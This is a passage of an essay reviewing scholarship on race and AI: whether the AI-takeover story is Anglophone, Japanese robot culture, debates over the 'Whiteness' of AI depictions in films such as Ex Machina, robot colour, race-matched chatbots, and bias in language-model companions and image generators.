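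Edward King's chapter treats Afrofuturism in Brazil as a form of resistance to algorithmic racism. Afrofuturism is art and fiction that imagines Black futures.

### Is the takeover story Anglophone?

Dihal's most controversial conclusion from the project is that the story of machines taking over the world is "very much an Anglophone Western narrative", as she told The Good Robot. In this story, a machine as intelligent as a human would be a second intelligent species, and the two would fight for supremacy. Dihal argued that people who grow up with older philosophies in Japan and China can find a place for an intelligent machine without expecting a fight, because these philosophies treat humans as one of many kinds of being, and humans do not compete for supremacy with mountains or trees.

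This is only partly right as a claim about origins. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, with its robot revolt, in Czech. The Egyptian Society for Science Fiction has published work about AI revolting against humans, although its writers could have taken the idea from American films. The claim is better supported if Dihal means that English-language films made the story dominant. She told Digital Earth that people almost everywhere know the Terminator.

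The danger could be real even if the story were purely Anglophone, just as someone who fears sharks only because of *Jaws* may still be swimming among them. A country's friendly robot stories would not make its machines safer. The comparison with mountains does not help much, because mountains have no goals, and humans have often fought with beings that do, including wolves and other humans. Something can also do harm without competing with us, as a river does when it floods a town.

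In the podcast, Dihal says that people need not understand intelligent machines as rivals. This is a claim about what people expect, and she does not go on to conclude that the danger is unreal. Someone could accept her account of where the story came from and still think a takeover likely. But her history gives anyone who finds a takeover plausible mainly because the idea is familiar a reason to look for better arguments.

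### Japan and the friendly robot

Much of Dihal's case rests on a contrast between a fearful West and a more welcoming East. A popular explanation is that in Japanese religion all things contain spirits, which blurs the line between people and machines. Dihal told Digital Earth that this is a "shortcut explanation" and that the reality is much more complex. She still maintained that the Japanese have mostly portrayed AI positively since the twentieth century. She was less careful about the reasons on the podcast, where she made ancient philosophy the main explanation for both Japan and China. The MENA study gives a similar account of why Japanese robots are friendly.

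Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, who study robotics in Japan, wrote the chapter of *Imagining AI* on "the politics of cultural difference". In a related article, *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, White and Katsuno (2022) explain that the Japanese words for intelligence and mind refer to the heart as well as the brain. Japanese researchers therefore connected machine intelligence with emotion and with having a body earlier than their English-speaking colleagues did. Mitsuo Nagamachi started a programme of "emotional engineering" in 1970, 25 years before Rosalind Picard at MIT proposed the field of affective computing, which tries to make computers recognise and express emotions.

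The difference is real, but Japanese engineers have also made use of it. White and Katsuno say that building a robot with a heart has long symbolized what makes Japanese technology distinctive, and that Japanese roboticists promote this image as often as foreign scholars do. But the emotional software in Pepper and in Sony's robot dog AIBO drew on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people everywhere show the same six basic emotions on their faces.

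Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Šabanović (2014) studied three Japanese projects, including the robot seal PARO, and found that scientists appealed to culture partly to make their work socially acceptable. The roboticists whom Gray (2026) interviewed often mentioned Shinto, Buddhism and friendly robots from popular culture. Gray treats these remarks as ways particular groups explain and justify their work, not as evidence of a single Japanese worldview. Roboticists who tell visitors that the Japanese have always loved machines are also defending their research, even if they believe what they say.

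Surveys of the public give the contrast some support. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, not including China. In the United States, 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. But the other countries where about half of adults were mainly concerned were Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, and of these only Australia is English-speaking. The question also did not distinguish people worried about losing a job from people worried about an AI takeover.

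South Korea's low figure doesn't fit the religious explanation well. The country has no Shinto tradition of its own and has millions of Christians, yet its people were the least worried in the survey. Its large electronics industry may be a better explanation.

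## Would more diverse depictions of AI be enough?

If films, adverts and gadgets mostly present AI as White, the obvious remedy is to make some of the machines look or sound like people of other races. In "The Whiteness of AI", Cave and Dihal mentioned the series *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent attempts to do this. A year later the philosopher Shelley Park replied in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*. Unlike Quillette, Park accepted that AI is mostly White, but she doubted that more diverse depictions would achieve much.

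### Park's reply

Cave and Dihal suggested that White designers make machines in their own image. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, points out that many of these designers are men, but many of their machines are feminine. David Hanson says he modelled Sophia's face partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife, and most voice assistants have gentle, patient female voices, rather like a pleasant secretary's. The stock pictures journalists use to illustrate AI are more masculine. Cave and Dihal's search for "artificial intelligence robot" returned 18 top images, and in 14 of them Park sees male robots with square jaws and broad shoulders, several posed like Rodin's *Thinker*.

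Park also argues that White machines are too varied for one explanation. The robot boy in *A.I.* is innocent and vulnerable, and Odi, an ageing android in *Humans*, malfunctions and faces being scrapped. Neither has the power or professional status that Cave and Dihal think makes people imagine AI as White.

Casting a different actor does not change the script either. James Earl Jones, who was Black, voiced Darth Vader, but the character still represents the dark side of the Force. Bender, the robot in *Futurama*, comes from a factory in Tijuana and spends his time drinking and gambling. Cave and Dihal had remarked that a White actor voices him, but Park answers that a Mexican actor would be performing the same stereotype.

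In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) agree with most of this, but deny that variety among White machines counts against their argument. In Western culture, they argue, a White character can be anything, including a thug or a thief, and audiences still see an individual, whereas a character of colour stands for a whole group and is limited to roles that fit the stereotype. They therefore claim that clever, powerful and benevolent machines are nearly always White, which is compatible with many White machines being stupid or wicked.

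This version is easier to defend, and a researcher could test it by listing the powerful machines in successful films and recording who played them. But the researcher would first have to decide what counts as a stereotype. For example, the Oracle in the *Matrix* films is a wise and influential computer program played by Black actresses. She seems to be a counterexample, but someone could object that the wise Black woman who exists to guide the hero is also a stereotype.

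The two sides disagree even about Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. Park thinks he is a "dark" savage who threatens White humanity. Cave and Dihal think his muscles represent the mind's conquest of the body, which is claimed as a White achievement, and add that the machine has to pass as White to complete its mission. If careful critics can draw opposite conclusions from the same character, readings of single films will not settle much.

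### Ava, Kyoko and Jasmine

Cave and Dihal's main example in the reply is Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014). Nathan, the rich head of a technology company, brings a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house. Caleb must judge whether Ava, an android, can convince him that she is a person even though he can see that she is a machine. Alicia Vikander, a White Swedish actress, plays Ava as eloquent, creative and manipulative. Ava passes the test by getting Caleb to help her escape.

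Cave and Dihal notice a second, unannounced test in the film, which Kyoko passes. Kyoko, played by Sonoya Mizuno, serves Nathan in silence and makes herself sexually available to him and Caleb. Nathan says she speaks no English. Caleb watches him abuse her for spilling wine and takes her for a human servant until she reveals that she is an android too. Cave and Dihal argue that neither Caleb nor the audience finds it strange for an Asian woman to be mute and obedient. Kyoko passes as human by fitting a stereotype, while Ava has to show that she has a mind. Jasmine, a Black android, appears only briefly and has no head.

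In 2022 Gerd Bayer, who works in cultural and postcolonial studies, published an objection to the original paper's use of *Ex Machina*. He agreed that AI is mostly portrayed as White but thought the film a poor example. The paper had illustrated it with a picture of Ava and mentioned none of the other androids. Bayer counted three White androids, three who are clearly not White, and Ava, whose body becomes a mixture when she repairs it with parts from the others. Nathan, the genius who built them all, is played by Oscar Isaac, a Hispanic actor. One android, played by the Mongolian actress Gana Bayarsaikhan, demands her freedom and smashes her own arms against the glass of her cell. At the end Ava and Kyoko take their revenge on Nathan, and Caleb, the "Whitest" character, is left locked in the house.

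Cave and Dihal's longer reading came out in October 2021, before Bayer's commentary. It covers Kyoko and Jasmine, but not Nathan's ethnicity, Bayarsaikhan's android or the ending. Cave and Dihal do not appear to have published a reply to Bayer.

Bayer is right about the original paper and about the number of androids, but the film's ending supports his argument less. Ava covers herself with an Asian android's skin, walks out and passes for human, while Kyoko dies helping her and the others stay behind in Nathan's wardrobes. This fits Cave and Dihal's hierarchy fairly well. Nathan is a bigger problem for their argument, because he designed the hierarchy and the film presents him as a drunken bully. Garland may therefore have put a racist fantasy on screen to expose it, which Cave and Dihal credit *Westworld* with doing.

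### The diversity dilemma

A company that builds household robots has a harder problem than a film director. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, described it in *Robotics has a race problem* (2019), before "The Whiteness of AI" appeared. He explains that a White robot leaves people of colour out of the imagined future, while a Black or Brown robot that fetches, cleans and obeys represents them as slaves. There is a precedent in "Rastus", a robot with black rubber skin that the American manufacturer Westinghouse promoted in 1930 as a caricature of a Black servant.

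Sparrow took 125 humanoid robots from a research database and sorted them by colour. Sixty-one were entirely white, 21 were white with a splash of another colour, and eight were mostly white. Only three were mainly black or brown. He concludes that people would probably see between 66 and 72 per cent of the 125 as White. The count covers only colour, so to connect colour to race, Sparrow relies on experiments in which participants assigned races to robots, and on the view that race exists wherever people recognise it and respond to it. On that view, it doesn't matter if the designer only wanted the robot to look clean and futuristic.

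Sparrow proposes building robots that people will struggle to assign a race, either by making them blue or green or by giving them no human shape. He admits that the colours might fail, because robots have stood for slaves for so long that people may see any humanoid servant that isn't white as Black or Brown. Dropping the human shape looks safer, since people don't assign a race to a machine like a washing machine. Cave and Dihal object that human features often help people to trust a machine, and that giving it a race can sometimes help too.

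Their evidence is a study of psychotherapy chatbots, *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations* (Liao, He and He, 2020). The researchers randomly assigned 212 people to a chatbot of their own race, a chatbot of another race or a control group. Matching by race affected how close people felt to the chatbot, how satisfied they were and whether they wanted to continue. Cave and Dihal, quoting the paper, add that the benefits were particularly strong for Black participants.

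Later results are less encouraging. *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021) reports on 406 people (165 White, 93 Black, 77 Latinx and 71 Asian), apparently including the earlier participants. They talked to personas such as Molly, Darnell and Camila, or to a plain robot called Robbie. Across the whole sample, matching the chatbot's race to the participant's made no significant difference. White participants felt closer to a chatbot of their own race than to one of another race (3.47 against 3.22), but were less comfortable confiding in it (3.78 against 3.93). The results for everyone else were inconclusive. Even the findings for White participants need caution, because the published statistics imply an analysis of more than 216 people, and only 165 participants were White.

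Liao also asked which persona people would choose. Black participants picked Ebony, a Black woman, seven times as often as chance would predict. But it isn't clear that they would benefit from this choice, because on most measures Robbie did about as well as a persona of the participant's own race. This supports Sparrow, because it suggests that a therapy chatbot would lose little by not having a race.

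In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 people do a job interview with a lifelike Black or White avatar and then rejected all of them. Trust after the interview was high whether or not the avatar's race matched the applicant's. But applicants interviewed by an avatar of another race perceived more ethnic bias. Those who shared only race or only gender with the avatar thought the process was less fair than those who shared both or neither. No single face would suit every applicant, and an employer who wanted to match them all would first have to ask or guess each applicant's race.

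Cave and Dihal's other two solutions come from fiction. One is to attack the stereotype openly, as *Westworld* does when Maeve, an android whom the park's White owners have cast as a brothel madam, leads the other androids to freedom. The other is simply to give a powerful part to an actor of colour, as *Outside the Wire* (2021) does with Anthony Mackie's android soldier. Both have drawbacks. *Westworld* has to show a great deal of exploitation to criticise it, and some viewers may enjoy the show without taking in the criticism. Mackie's android is intelligent and has a moral argument, but he also tries to fire a nuclear missile at the United States, so the role does little to correct the stereotype of the dangerous Black man.

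Neither solution helps the robot company much. Maeve can refuse her role, but a robot that someone has bought still has to do the cleaning. That leaves the company with Sparrow's solution or letting customers choose a robot's race.

### What happens when companies change the cast

Meta tried more diverse AI characters in 2023, when it introduced AI-run profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One of them, Liv, called herself a "proud Black queer momma of two" and described her love of Kwanzaa and her mother's collard greens. The profiles went viral in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut them down.

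Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested whether this was an isolated case. They told three language models to play companions of different races and genders, without asking for any stereotypical traits, and gave each companion two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure aggression and submissiveness in people. Asian men scored as more submissive than White men in all three models. In the two models that anyone can download, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men scored as more aggressive than White men. This is good evidence for Park's point, because the researchers varied only the companions' race and gender, and the stereotypes came from the models. However, companions might behave differently over weeks of chatting than they do on a questionnaire.

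The researchers also interviewed 12 people who use AI companions. Some disliked obvious racial signals but still expected a companion of a particular race to give culturally distinctive answers. A developer could avoid stereotypes by making every companion behave identically, but then a companion's race would be only a label.

### Race in generated images

Cave and Dihal used a search engine to look for pictures of AI in 2020. People can now generate such pictures instead. Researchers have mostly counted the people in generated images rather than the robots, so the evidence is only indirectly relevant to the thesis.

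*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 8,000 pictures of people at work from four versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. The people looked White in 59.1 per cent of the pictures, and the share rose from 56.7 per cent in the oldest version to 62.0 per cent in the newest. Engineers (50.5 per cent) and scientists (54.2 per cent) looked White less often than the average worker, largely because more of them looked Asian.

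These figures do not fit Cave and Dihal's explanation well. If people picture intelligence and professional status as White, and the generators learned from people's pictures, scientists should look Whiter than other workers. Cave and Dihal could answer that the Asian engineer is also a stereotype, but their original explanation would not have predicted it. The 59 per cent figure is not obviously too high either. It is far above the White share of the world's population but close to that of the United States, where about 58 per cent of people were non-Hispanic White at the 2020 census. The study does not compare its results with the real workforce, leaving that for later work.

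Other generators give different results. *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot favoured White men when asked for software engineers. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares three generators with population statistics and reports that Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people more than the other two did. These differences suggest that the results depend on the companies' own choices as well as on the culture their data come from.

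The most relevant result for robots may come from images of objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) examined 8,000 AI-generated images of objects such as teddy bears and laptops, some made with prompts that mentioned a group of people. Mentioning Black people could produce a whole set of chocolate-brown bears. Objects generated without mentioning any group looked most like those made for White and middle-aged people. This supports Cave and Dihal's claim that Whiteness works as an unnoticed default, even for things. The result doesn't address their other explanations, which concern intelligence and the wish for a White utopia.

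Some evidence also suggests that changing the pictures changes what people think. In the experiments reported in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants looked at six generated images and then answered a question. Those who saw a more inclusive set gave less biased answers than people who saw no images, and it made no difference whether the label credited an artist or an AI. The researchers asked the question straight after showing the images, so the effect may not last.

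### The people behind the machine

Park's last objection would apply however AI were depicted. Cave and Dihal argued that a White robot servant offers its owner leisure without contact with servants of colour. Park replies that the owner still relies on people of colour, who do much of the hard and badly paid work that goes into a device like Amazon's Alexa. Park expects the demand for this work to grow.

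Cave and Dihal concede that solving the diversity dilemma would be "only scratching the surface". Their example is Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), in which Mexican workers stay in their home towns and operate robots in the United States by remote control. Americans see the robots and enjoy what they produce, but never see the workers. Yet Cave and Dihal respond to this complaint about labour by asking for more works like Rivera's. A film can show audiences that the workers exist, and a campaign for better pay may begin there, but it would still need people to run it.

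Other critics start with the labour and data behind AI. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac published "Decolonial AI" in the same 2020 volume of *Philosophy & Technology* as "The Whiteness of AI". According to Woodgate's summary for the Data Ethics Club, a reading group, they look for colonial patterns in what AI does: algorithmic oppression, which places one group below another; algorithmic exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of people; and algorithmic dispossession, which concentrates power, assets or rights in the hands of a few.

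The club's example of exploitation was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where people in poorer regions do low-paid work for companies whose staff they never meet. Liao used Mechanical Turk and a similar site to recruit participants for research on depictions of AI, and paid them $3 for a session of about 16 minutes.

In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", an essay Cave and Dihal included in *Imagining AI*, Abeba Birhane argues that Western technology firms now seek the kind of control over African societies that colonial governments once took by force. In Birhane's account, their products are poorly suited to African problems, crowd out local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Dihal's objection to donated technology is similar, but the companies Birhane describes expect to make money.

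Suppose a foreign company sells a loan app in Kenya, with a friendly chatbot to answer questions. Sparrow would first change the chatbot's appearance so that borrowers did not assign it a race, though the interest rate could stay the same. Cave and Dihal's papers also begin with how the machine looks and what part it plays. But when the University of Cambridge announced the 2020 paper, Dihal warned that developers must become more diverse if AI is not to make racial inequality worse. Park offers no programme, but would begin by questioning the wish for a servant who is always available. Birhane would want Kenyans to build and control the app. Mohamed, Png and Isaac would first ask the developers to examine the app's politics, write down their assumptions and learn from the borrowers.

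Members of the Data Ethics Club liked these last proposals but doubted that many people could act on them. Woodgate reports that they feared researchers who took the time to do so would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, and that companies would not pay staff to think critically about anything beyond their main job. They concluded that some of the change would have to come from regulation.
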